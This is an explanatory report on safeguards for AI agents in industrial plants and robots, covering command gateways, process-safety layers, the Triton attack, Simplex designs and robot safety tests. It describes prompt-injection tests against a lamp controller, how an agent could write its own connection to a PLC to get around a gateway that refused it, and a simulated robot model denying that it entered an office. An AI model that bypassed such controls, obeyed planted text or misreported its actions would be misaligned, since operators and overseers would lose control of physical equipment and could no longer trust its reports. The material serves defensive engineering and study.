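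The gateway can also test a command before it takes effect. A DCP message can be marked so that the device predicts the result without changing anything. Modbus has no such mode, so an older plant would need a simulation. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) run each proposed action in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the plant, and check the outcome against rules. If an action fails the check, the agent receives the reasons and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, a cautious fallback program or a human operator takes over. A trial run is only as accurate as the model of the plant. For example, a simulation that omits a pump can't show that the pump will overheat.

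Finally, the gateway logs the agent's commands under an identity that belongs only to the agent. If the agent uses an engineer's login to raise the tank's level, the log will show that the engineer did it. MCP requests include the name of the program that sent them, but the program supplies that name itself, so the log should use the identity associated with the access token. MCP recommends that the agent's software record its tool calls, but the gateway needs its own record because an intruder who has taken over the agent may be able to alter the agent's log.

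### Two tests of the checks

The scripted tests in *IndustriConnect*, from March 2026, made 2,820 tool calls to simulated equipment in 870 runs. Besides the ordinary and faulty runs described earlier, Xavier and colleagues ran stress tests, including one that restarted the simulated endpoint in the middle of an operation. The adapter for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, failed this test every time because it hadn't reconnected within a second, though it did reconnect in other tests that allowed three seconds. A plant's gateway therefore can't assume that a command has arrived and should read the value back to check. The Modbus adapter read values back in a few milliseconds.

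The checks in *IndustriConnect* cover only a small part of the list above. The Modbus adapter's only limit on values is the 16-bit check. The adapters treat all callers alike and keep no audit log. Xavier and colleagues say the switches for disabling writes are "configuration controls, not authentication". They recommend permissions for each tool, a log of every write, authentication between adapter and equipment, and human approval for safety-critical writes.

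In a May 2026 study, Yang gave five real models from four Chinese developers tools to set a smart lamp's brightness, change its label and restart it. He wrote 60 prompts meant to cause bad calls and ran each three times on every model. Some prompts asked for impossible values or for actions the agent had no permission to take. Others contained prompt injections based on templates from an existing security benchmark. The models produced 675 usable calls, and Yang ran each call through the checks of four systems to see which would reject it before it reached the lamp.

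The agent had no permission to restart the lamp. DCP refused all 138 of its calls to do so, and plain MCP refused none. Of the 160 calls that followed a prompt injection, DCP refused 125 (78 per cent) and plain MCP refused 2. A conventional web interface with well-written rules did as well as DCP in both cases.

The perfect score follows from the design, since the agent's token didn't include permission to restart, and a program that checks this correctly will refuse the call every time. It is more informative that the models made the forbidden call 138 times, because this shows how often the rule was needed. In 153 of the 160 injection cases, the model copied planted text into the lamp's label instead of following the planted instruction to restart the lamp. DCP stopped 118 of these calls with limits on the length and form of the text. In a first run with 295 calls, DCP had no such limits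 and refused 30 per cent of the injection calls, while the web interface refused 50 per cent. After Yang added the limits in 12 lines of code, DCP matched the web interface.

Yang, who designed DCP, argues that safety belongs in the protocol, but the tie suggests that the rules matter more than the protocol that carries them. He tested MCP without the access rules in its specification, which include scopes that could have blocked the restarts. MCP tools can also declare limits on numbers and text. DCP's main advantage is that it needs only 0.6 kilobytes of extra working memory on a device, so it fits on chips that can't run a web server. The checks added no measurable delay to a command and its reply, which took about 15.6 milliseconds with or without them.

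The 35 injection calls that got through did no harm beyond giving a lamp a strange label. In a plant, similar text could end up in a field that another agent reads later. The lamp is also simpler to control safely than most industrial equipment, because any permitted brightness is safe whatever the other lamps are doing.

### A closed valve and a running pump

Suppose a centrifugal pump pushes water through an outlet valve into tank 2. An operator asks the agent, which has permission to operate both the pump and the valve, to take the line out of service. The agent sends a command to close the valve by setting it to 0 per cent, which is within the permitted range of 0 to 100. A moment later, it sends a command to stop the pump, and "stop" is also a permitted value. But the gateway allows six commands an hour, spaced ten minutes apart, so it refuses the second command.

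The pump now runs against a closed valve. Almost no water moves, and the energy from the motor heats the water inside the pump. If the pump transfers a power P to a mass of water m with specific heat c, the temperature rises at a rate of

P ÷ (m × c)

At 5 kilowatts, 20 kilograms of water heats up by about 3.6 °C a minute. Ignoring heat lost through the casing, water that starts at 15 °C reaches 51 °C by the time the gateway would accept the command to stop. If the agent doesn't try again, the water reaches 100 °C after about 24 minutes, and the pump's seals may fail before that. The only command the gateway allowed was within its range, and refusing the next one caused the danger. A command that makes the plant safer, such as stopping a pump, should not count towards a rate limit.

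Exempting the stop command isn't enough, because the agent might fail to send it or the message might get lost. A better range for the valve can't help either. Closing the valve is correct when the pump is off and dangerous when it is still running, but the command is the same in both cases. A gateway that checks only the command must always allow it or always refuse it. It needs a rule that also depends on the state of the process, such as this one.

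| What the gateway reads | Response to "close the valve" |
|---|---|
| The pump is off and no water is flowing | Allow |
| The pump is running | Refuse |
| The pump reports that it is off, but water is flowing | Refuse and alert an operator |
| The latest reading is more than five seconds old | Refuse until a new reading arrives |

Even this rule is too simple for some plants. Operators sometimes close the valve slowly before they stop a centrifugal pump, so that the moving water doesn't slam back through the pipe. The pump may run against the closed valve briefly, but it has to stop soon afterwards. It is safer to give the agent a single operation called "take the line out of service" and have the PLC carry out the engineers' sequence. The agent then can't get the order wrong, and a lost connection can't interrupt the sequence halfway. DCP can't yet treat commands to several devices as one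 operation, which Yang calls a real gap.

Writing rules for every combination of equipment states soon becomes impossible. Ten valves and five pumps, each with only two settings, have 32,768 combined states. Engineers can reduce them to a few named modes, such as filling, holding and cleaning, and list what the agent may do in each. These modes and permitted actions form a finite state machine, which Vyas and Mercangöz also use to limit what their agents may do. They generated 180 such machines at random, with 4 to 25 states, and asked models to find a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. When a program checked each plan and returned the errors, GPT-4o and its smaller version always found a permitted route within five further attempts.

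Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably need fewer attempts. But the test supplied random state machines that didn't represent real equipment. In a plant, the hard part is writing a state machine that includes every dangerous combination. If it leaves one out, such as one involving a closed valve, the software can check a plan correctly and still miss the danger.

The gateway also has to know the current state of the equipment, which it learns from the same network that carries its commands. If the network has no authentication, an intruder can report that the pump is off when it is running. Even accurate readings can become outdated. The gateway may read that the pump is off and send the command to close the valve just as an operator starts the pump from the SCADA screen. A PLC that controls both devices can avoid this with an interlock, a rule in its own program that blocks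 one action while another is under way. The PLC checks the pump on every cycle, whoever sent the command. The interlock is the better choice for combinations that are dangerous regardless of the sender, and the gateway can add the limits that apply only to agents.

### Routes around the gateway

The main objection to relying on a gateway is that the equipment still accepts commands from anyone who reaches it another way. In Yang's design, devices by default treat every message on the wire as approved by the gateway. He chose this to keep cheap devices simple, and recommends adding a cryptographic code on shared wiring. A PLC in an old plant works the same way because Modbus provides no means of checking who sent a command. The intruders in Lviv sent their commands straight to the heating controllers, so even a perfect gateway for agents elsewhere on the network would not have seen them.

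An agent may also be able to bypass the gateway, because many agents can write and run programs. On a laptop connected to the control network, such an agent could open its own connection to a PLC after the gateway refused a command it considered necessary, even without malicious intent. The Control Design article on MCP claims that AI agents cannot bypass the translation layer to reach the machine, but this assumes that the agent has no tools outside that layer.

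Supporters of the gateway can reply that the owner should make it the agent's only route to the equipment. The agent runs on a separate network, and a firewall lets only the gateway through to the PLCs. Signing the messages between the gateway and the PLC adds protection if the PLC rejects unsigned ones. These measures restrict the agent fairly well, but the SCADA software and the engineers' workstations still need their own routes to the equipment, which an intruder can use.

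An owner could send everyone's commands through the gateway. The agent's limits would then hinder operators, who may need to make more than six changes an hour in an emergency. The gateway would need different rules for different senders, and it can apply them only if it can tell the senders apart. Checking everyone's commands therefore requires authenticating them, at least up to the gateway.

The gateway is also a valuable target, because it is connected to the agent and allowed to command the equipment. An intruder who takes it over can switch off its checks. An engineer can reduce the damage by repeating the most important limits in the PLC, so that the controller for tank 2 refuses any setpoint above 4.0 metres, including one from the SCADA software or a forged message. That limit stays in place until somebody reprograms the PLC to remove it.

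## The case for a safety system the agent cannot reach

Process-safety engineers assume that the control system, including any limits stored in its PLCs, will one day fail or that someone will take it over. They work out the worst thing the equipment could then do and build a separate safeguard that makes that outcome physically impossible. If they succeed, no command from an operator, an intruder or an agent can burst a vessel or destroy a turbine.

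Engineers developed this approach long before AI agents existed, to protect against failed sensors and tired operators, and it works regardless of why a command was bad.

### Protection layers and safety integrity levels

Suppose an agent sets the temperature of a closed, steam-heated vessel. If it sets the temperature far too high, the pressure rises. The ordinary PLC should keep the pressure within its limits. If it doesn't, a safety function uses a second pressure sensor and a separate controller to shut a separate valve in the steam line. If that fails too, a relief valve releases the pressure. Engineers call these safeguards protection layers.

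Two international standards cover the safety function. IEC 61508 deals with electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. A demand is any occasion when the function has to act. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes interlocks from trips, which detect that the process has passed a limit and move it to a safe state. HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless there is a good reason for them, so somebody normally has to reset the equipment before it restarts.

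The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions that act often, the standards count dangerous failures per hour instead. According to itemis, a software company, these numbers apply only to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor. A software fault has no meaningful probability of this kind, so the standards also regulate how developers work. An attack is even less like a random failure, because the attacker chooses when it happens.

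### How often every layer fails

Suppose that, f times a year, a command that would burst the vessel gets past the ordinary controls. If the safety function fails on a fraction p₁ of demands and the relief valve on a fraction p₂, then

accidents per year = f × p₁ × p₂

If both layers each fail once in 100 demands, 0.1 bad commands a year would cause 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year, or one every 100,000 years. With 10 bad commands a year, there would be one accident every 1,000 years.

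The numbers are illustrative but typical. A table in the standard textbook from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists one failure in 100 demands for a well-designed and maintained relief valve. HSE doesn't let owners claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, for a control system not designated as safety-related.

The second case has too many demands for the failure figure of one in 100, which applies to functions that face few demands (for HSE, no more than one a year). Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain how to correct the calculation in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Bridges and Dowell are two of the originators of this method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A safety function that has failed silently stays failed until a test or a demand reveals it. If it fails λ times a year and staff test it every T years,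 it has on average a λT/2 chance of being out of order. A chance of 0.01 with yearly tests therefore means that it fails 0.02 times a year. With ten demands a year, a demand soon follows almost every failure, so the relief valve has to act about 0.02 times a year, not the 0.1 obtained by multiplying ten demands by 0.01.

The corrected rate is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 accidents per year, or one in 5,000 years. This assumes that staff notice when the relief valve has opened and repair the safety function before the next bad command.

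With an agent, f is the hardest number to know. The agent in the earlier example, which adjusts setpoints every five minutes, makes about 105,000 changes a year. To stay at 0.1 bad commands a year, the agent and all the checks behind it could let through only about one dangerous change per million. At one in 10,000, about ten dangerous changes would get through each year. So the gateway's checks are still needed even with a safety system. HSE likewise says that designers have to account for control system failures that can place more demands on the safety system.

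The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that the relief valve is just as likely to work when the safety function has failed as when it hasn't, and that the cause of the bad command affects neither of them. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000, a shared cause, such as a mistake by the same maintenance team, disables both layers. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the accident rate rises from one in 100,000 years to one in about 9,000. An intruder who disables the safety function before sending the command raises p₁ to 1, which increases the attack's chance of bursting the vessel from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

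Bridges and colleagues call any calculated rate below one in 10,000 years meaningless. Their main evidence comes from nuclear power, where companies seeking licences calculated one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or one in 1,800. The comparison is rough because it combines very different reactor designs and uses an outdated total of reactor-years. Doubling that total would still leave meltdowns hundreds of times as frequent as predicted. The figure of 100,000 years for the vessel therefore can't be taken literally. Such calculations are better for comparing designs, for instance with and without a relief valve.

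### Keeping safety separate from control

*Integrated and Separate* (2017), from the 61508 Association, lists several reasons IEC 61511 gives for separating the safety system from the control system. One failure is less likely to disable both systems. Engineers can change the control program often without touching the safety program, and they have less to analyse when they check the safety system. Separation also makes it harder for someone with access to the control system to alter the safety functions.

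The association describes four designs, which the table sets beside their consequences for an intruder.

| Design | What the two systems share | What an intruder on the control network can try |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and often not even a supplier | Only routes such as laptops and removable drives |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the controllers | Messages over that link |
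| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | The safety controller itself, if the firewall lets the traffic through |
| Common | The controller | The device that runs both programs |

In 2017, the association called the air gap a "legacy concept" and reported that integrated systems were becoming more common, though it acknowledged that security risks grow with integration. Products of all four kinds can be certified under IEC 61508, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate how separate the two systems are.

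A SIL can also overstate how well an installed system performs. According to Bridges and colleagues, the calculation in the standards covers only the instruments. It leaves out human errors such as forgetting to switch the function back on after maintenance, or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They think a function rated SIL 3 on paper can perform at only SIL 1 in the plant because of such errors.

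Canadian nuclear rules require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. The paper argues that engineers should avoid complexity wherever they can. A small safety program that does one job is much easier to check than a large one that also runs the plant.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery that press reports place in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the office network to the plant network and then to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the research organisation MITRE, cites a security company's finding that the intruders had been in the office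 network for at least a year by then.

The Schneider Electric controllers were meant to shut the process down in an emergency. The malware, later named Triton, gave the intruders remote control of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the aim was to let the safety system operate unsafely while appearing to work normally.

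The plan failed because the malware contained errors. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the refinery automatically went into a safe state. The Justice Department counts two emergency shutdowns, and the FBI dates the use of the malware to June and August. The specialists who supported the safety system didn't recognise an attack at first. The company called in security experts only after repeated failures, and those experts found the intruders. The refinery was down for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

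After the August shutdown, the intruders broke into a file server to learn how the company had responded. In 2018, according to the US indictment, they tried and failed to hack a company that ran similar refineries in the United States. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh. The allegations in the indictment have not been proven in court.

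Triton is evidence both for and against the safety engineers' view. The controllers stopped the plant, as a safety system should when something is wrong with it. But the refinery escaped harm because the intruders made programming errors. If the malware had worked, the calculation for the vessel would have been useless, because the intruders could have both disabled the safety function and sent the bad command. They might not even have needed to send the command, because a mistake by an operator or an agent could have made the process unsafe months later, with the safety function still disabled.

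Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the owner hadn't properly separated the safety network, and that poor security practices allowed the intruders to reprogram the controllers. The FBI recommends putting every safety system on an isolated network. It also recommends that the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write the safety program, never connect to any other network.

The FBI advises owners of safety controllers to control and audit the position of the key switch, and to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in the programming position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises removing the key and locking it away. The switch offers no protection if someone leaves it in the programming position for convenience.

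In an integrated design, the easiest route from an agent to the safety system may be a shared engineering workstation. The 61508 Association expects such a workstation to have access protection that prevents inadvertent changes to the safety program. This helps prevent an engineer's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an agent running in the engineer's session. A separate workstation with no agent on it avoids the problem. If the agent needs to know the safety system's status, the owner can send that status out through a one-way gateway, which the FBI also recommends.

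CISA advises owners to divide their networks further at several places, including the boundary between control and safety systems. It also warns against buying equipment that relies on an air gap for its security. In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a new version of the controller that fixed the flaw Triton had exploited, but the FBI reported almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

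### Relief valves, overspeed trips and hardwired interlocks

Some safety devices contain no software, so nobody can attack them over a network. In a simple relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel, and the pressure inside pushes back with a force proportional to the disc's area. If the disc has an area of 5 square centimetres and the spring holds it with 500 newtons, the valve starts to open at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure. To change that limit, somebody has to go to the valve and adjust or replace the spring.

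A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine in a similar way. A spring holds a small weight inside the rotating shaft. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the speed, so running 10 per cent too fast increases the force by 21 per cent. At the chosen speed, the weight overcomes the spring, moves outwards and releases a latch, which closes the steam valve. Many newer turbines use electronic trips, which may contain software, so an owner has to check which kind is installed.

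A hardwired interlock uses switches and relays. In the earlier pump example, the trapped water heated up by 3.6 °C a minute. A temperature switch wired into the motor's power circuit could cut the power at 60 °C. Starting from 15 °C, the pump would stop after twelve and a half minutes, regardless of what the agent or the gateway did. The same kind of circuit can shut a water tank's inlet valve when a float rises too high. It works best with a valve that a spring closes when the power fails, because a broken wire then also leaves the valve safely closed.

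Some hazards don't allow such a simple solution. HSE distinguishes passive actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which needs power and water. An intruder who can cut the electricity can defeat an active measure without tampering with its controller, unless the measure has an independent power supply.

Simple devices can also fail because of human error. Relief valves often have isolation valves next to them so that staff can remove them for maintenance. In studies that several companies shared, staff had mistakenly left these isolation valves closed between 1 and 4 per cent of the time, even though tags marked them to be kept open. Bridges and colleagues report that an industry guidebook therefore listed the failure rate for such a relief valve as one in 10 demands, unless a site could prove a better rate. In the vessel example, this raises the accident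 rate tenfold, to one in 10,000 years. One remedy is to install two relief valves with a three-way valve between them, which keeps a full path open even while staff switch from one to the other.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* develops this thinking into a method for the whole life of a plant. The laboratory is part of the US Department of Energy and has assessed infrastructure for decades. Engineers using the method consider at the design stage what a successful cyberattack could make the equipment do, and they design out the worst results. The method complements security standards.

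The laboratory ranks possible measures much as safety officers rank protection for workers. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something less dangerous, then add an engineered control such as a relief valve. A written procedure is usually cheap but less effective, and equipment that only reduces the consequences comes last.

Suppose a waterworks disinfects its water with chlorine, and an agent can set the dosing pump. The usual storage tank holds enough for a month. Between the storage tank and the pump, an engineer could add a small day tank that holds the equivalent of 3 kilograms of chlorine and that staff refill by hand. If a bad command emptied the day tank into a reservoir of 1,000 cubic metres, the mixed water would contain 3 milligrams per litre. If people can safely drink water with up to 5 milligrams per litre, a full day's supply in one dose would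 do no harm. This protection doesn't depend on the gateway, the PLC or the pump's settings, but it does require staff to fill the tank only once a day and the reservoir to be reasonably full.

Engineered controls, whether physical or algorithmic, can't guarantee that the worst results of an attack will be stopped or at least reduced, although Idaho National Laboratory says they do. Somebody might alter the software in an algorithmic control, and even a relief valve sometimes fails. The day tank comes closer to a guarantee because the chlorine that could cause the harm isn't there. Such solutions cost least when a plant is still being designed. In an existing plant, a new tank may take months of work, whereas a gateway rule takes an afternoon.

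### The Simplex design

Shutting down is not always safe, and an aircraft in flight can't do it at all. Even where stopping is safe, an owner may want the benefits of an untrusted controller without shutting down after each mistake. The Simplex design offers a way to do this. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (recounted in Crenshaw 2008).

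Simplex has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, and a simple safety controller, which engineers have verified. A decision module chooses which one controls the equipment. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule using two sets of states. A state is admissible if the equipment is within all its limits, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep the equipment within those limits indefinitely from that state. A car travelling at high speed towards a wall ten metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because it is too late to brake. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the state is still recoverable.

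For the water tank, an engineer can calculate the switching point. Suppose the tank overflows at 4.5 metres, and the fully open inlet valve raises the water by 1 centimetre a second. The valve takes 30 seconds to close, during which the flow falls steadily to zero, so the water rises as much as it would in 15 seconds at full flow. If the decision module checks the level every 5 seconds, it has to switch at

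4.5 − 0.01 × (5 + 15) = 4.3 metres

The agent can control the valve freely while the water level is below 4.3 metres, even if its target is 35 metres. Once a check finds the level at 4.3 metres or above, the safety controller shuts the valve, and the water stops rising at no more than 4.5 metres. Unlike a range check at the gateway, this rule doesn't require evaluating the agent's command. The agent can regain control of the valve when the level has fallen again.

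Aircraft already use this idea. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747 (*Certified Control*, 2021). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over with a predefined roll and pull-up. Researchers have also applied Simplex to AI controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In their case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

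The latest work extends the design to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the runtime layer because completely verifying realistic systems with learned components is still not feasible. *GURU* (2026) places AI agents under a rules engine that serves as the decision module, with validated conventional programs as the fallback.

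Simplex needs a good model of the equipment. If the tank's valve has become stiff and takes 60 seconds to close, the water reaches 4.65 metres and overflows. An engineer who allows for this has to set Simplex to switch at 4.15 metres, which gives the agent less freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. Its method calculates the recoverable region during operation, for current conditions, to give the untrusted controller more freedom. The robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

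The design also gives no protection if an intruder can alter the safety controller or the decision module, because *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the system is safe only if both run correctly. On a plant network without authentication, the intruder could also send a false water level without altering either. The decision module therefore needs the same separation as a safety instrumented system, and preferably a sensor wired directly to it.

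A second copy of the agent's model would be a poor safety controller, even on a separate computer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate components remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in systems that learn. Planted text that misleads one copy may well mislead the other, just as one maintenance team can disable two layers of protection. GURU cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

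Imitating the Simplex pattern doesn't make software safe. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice for industrial plants, also treats the model as untrusted and has a separate program judge its proposals, but the paper states that this setup doesn't inherit the formal guarantees of a verified design. Buyers of any product sold as a Simplex system should ask which part someone has verified, and for what equipment.

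### Unforeseen hazards, outages and slow wear

All these layers protect only against hazards that somebody thought of. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks, injured 43 people and cost around £1 billion. Bridges and colleagues argue that, before the accident, most analysts would have expected the petrol to collect in the containment basin around the tank and, at worst, burn there. The layers that engineers now consider necessary would therefore have looked excessive.

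An agent can introduce new hazards, for instance by using two machines together in a way no operator has. CISA lists bypassed safety processes as a risk of AI in plants, and asks owners to make sure their safety procedures cover the ways an AI system can fail. An owner who connects an agent should therefore repeat the hazard study. Bridges and colleagues advise finishing the search for hazards before calculating accident rates, because the calculations distract people from the search.

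A safety system also doesn't keep the plant running. The refinery that Triton hit lost several days of production because its safety system shut it down. An intruder who wants an outage can cause one by pushing the process past a limit that triggers a shutdown. In Kyiv, the attackers cut off electricity by opening circuit breakers, which leaves the line itself in a safe state. A relief valve would not have prevented the loss of heating in Lviv's apartments. Shutdowns are also risky because accidents can happen during the restart, and Bridges and colleagues warn that unnecessary safety functions cause unnecessary shutdowns.

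Smaller harms don't trip the safety system. A brewery's agent that lets a fermentation tank run six degrees too warm may ruin the beer without endangering the tank. A turbine with a trip at 110 per cent of its normal speed can run at 108 per cent for months and wear out early. Stuxnet also damaged the centrifuges slowly. To catch such harm, an owner needs someone to check measurements of vibration, wear and product quality that the agent can't alter.

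## The case for building safety into robots and their models

Shutting off the steam makes a pressure vessel safe, and nobody needs to stand beside it while it runs. A robot that works among people has to reach into the space they occupy, often holding something hot, heavy or sharp. Stopping it can also do harm. A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its legs, so it falls if someone cuts the power. If a 35-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 240 joules, equal to its kinetic energy at 3.7 metres a second. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a worse crash than the one it avoided.

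Robotics laboratories want the model that controls a robot to judge whether an action is dangerous and choose a safer one, while conventional controls limit force, speed and distance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts and can trigger simpler systems such as collision avoidance. The report calls the model's part in this semantic safety, which covers common-sense rules for places where people live and work. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) give the example that a robot should not hand a child a hot cup of coffee. A robot could break that rule even while moving slowly and gently and without touching anyone.

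### What language models can now do with robots

Until recently, general-purpose language models were poor at controlling robots. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and researchers found that it could control robot arms without having been trained on them. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than π0.5, a model made for robots, but took about 285 times as long for each call.

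In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Artificial Analysis reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

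Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every model designed to control robots, but describes robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

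Google DeepMind also builds specialised models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, it controlled the hands and arms of a humanoid that picked and packed parts, while a second model tracked the work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a success rate of 96 per cent, or one failure in 25 operations. A factory can tolerate that rate if the failures are misplaced boxes.

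### The ASIMOV tests

DeepMind's safety tests, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, began in March 2025 with questions based on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) also reports tests of models given a written constitution, or list of rules. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched the desired ones 92.0 per cent of the time with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 93.2 per cent with a constitution that DeepMind's Gemini wrote.

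Jindal and colleagues followed with ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. It has three parts:

- In 319 written scenarios, the model judges which injury is likely and whether a proposed action would help. In one, a three-year-old has his grandmother's pill in his mouth, and the robot proposes to tell her.
- In 164 images, the model has to respect the limits of a particular robot. If each arm can lift 10 kilograms, it must not choose a 25-kilogram box.
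- In 287 short videos, the model names the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury.

The three best models then available recognised the likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios. They did far worse with images, where every model broke the robot's stated limits at least 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment in 56 per cent of the videos. All these models have since had successors, so the scores are out of date, but newer tests have also found that models do worse with images than with text.

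ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the new reasoning model as DeepMind's safest so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby, but gives no scores. The model can stop the robot when somebody comes too close. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the robot resumes only when the space is empty again.

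These tests leave out much of what a site owner needs to know. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the tests of timely safety responses use simulations and videos, and that nobody has measured the full delay from danger to response on real robots. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but does not certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

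### From good answers to bad actions

A model can give safe answers about a situation and still act dangerously in it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then simulated with the model controlling a robot. The models almost always behaved well in text, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these numbers don't predict how often a household robot would fail in these ways. But the researchers were a group within Anthropic's own fellowship programme and had no obvious reason to make Claude look worse.

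Robocurve, which tests robot models, directly told three of them to perform five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly among the 15 combinations of model and task, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials.

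A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do harm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists three conditions: the model accepts the request, the planner produces a plan that fits it, and the robot can carry the plan out. If these happen with probabilities a, b and c, each given the one before, then

chance of harm = a × b × c

A robot that accepts 90 per cent of dangerous requests, finds a workable plan for 80 per cent of those and carries out 20 per cent of the plans does harm in response to about 14 per cent of dangerous requests. If it carries out 41 per cent of the plans instead, roughly the improvement that XDOF measured in two months, that share rises to about 30 per cent with no change in the model's judgement. Robots' clumsiness has limited the harm they do, but this limit is weakening as they become more capable.

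Zhu and colleagues carried out the broadest test so far, in November 2026. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. Some requests are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. Others are harmless but need a careful route. Some become dangerous halfway through, such as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The researchers also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

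They then added LEASH, a set of three checks around the model that plans the robot's actions. A separate, faster model uses the current camera images to score the safety of the task, each action, and each operation that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. If the score is too low, the software blocks the step and the planning model has to find another. Both models receive the same written safety policy. The table shows how often each planning model caused harm.

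| Planning model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
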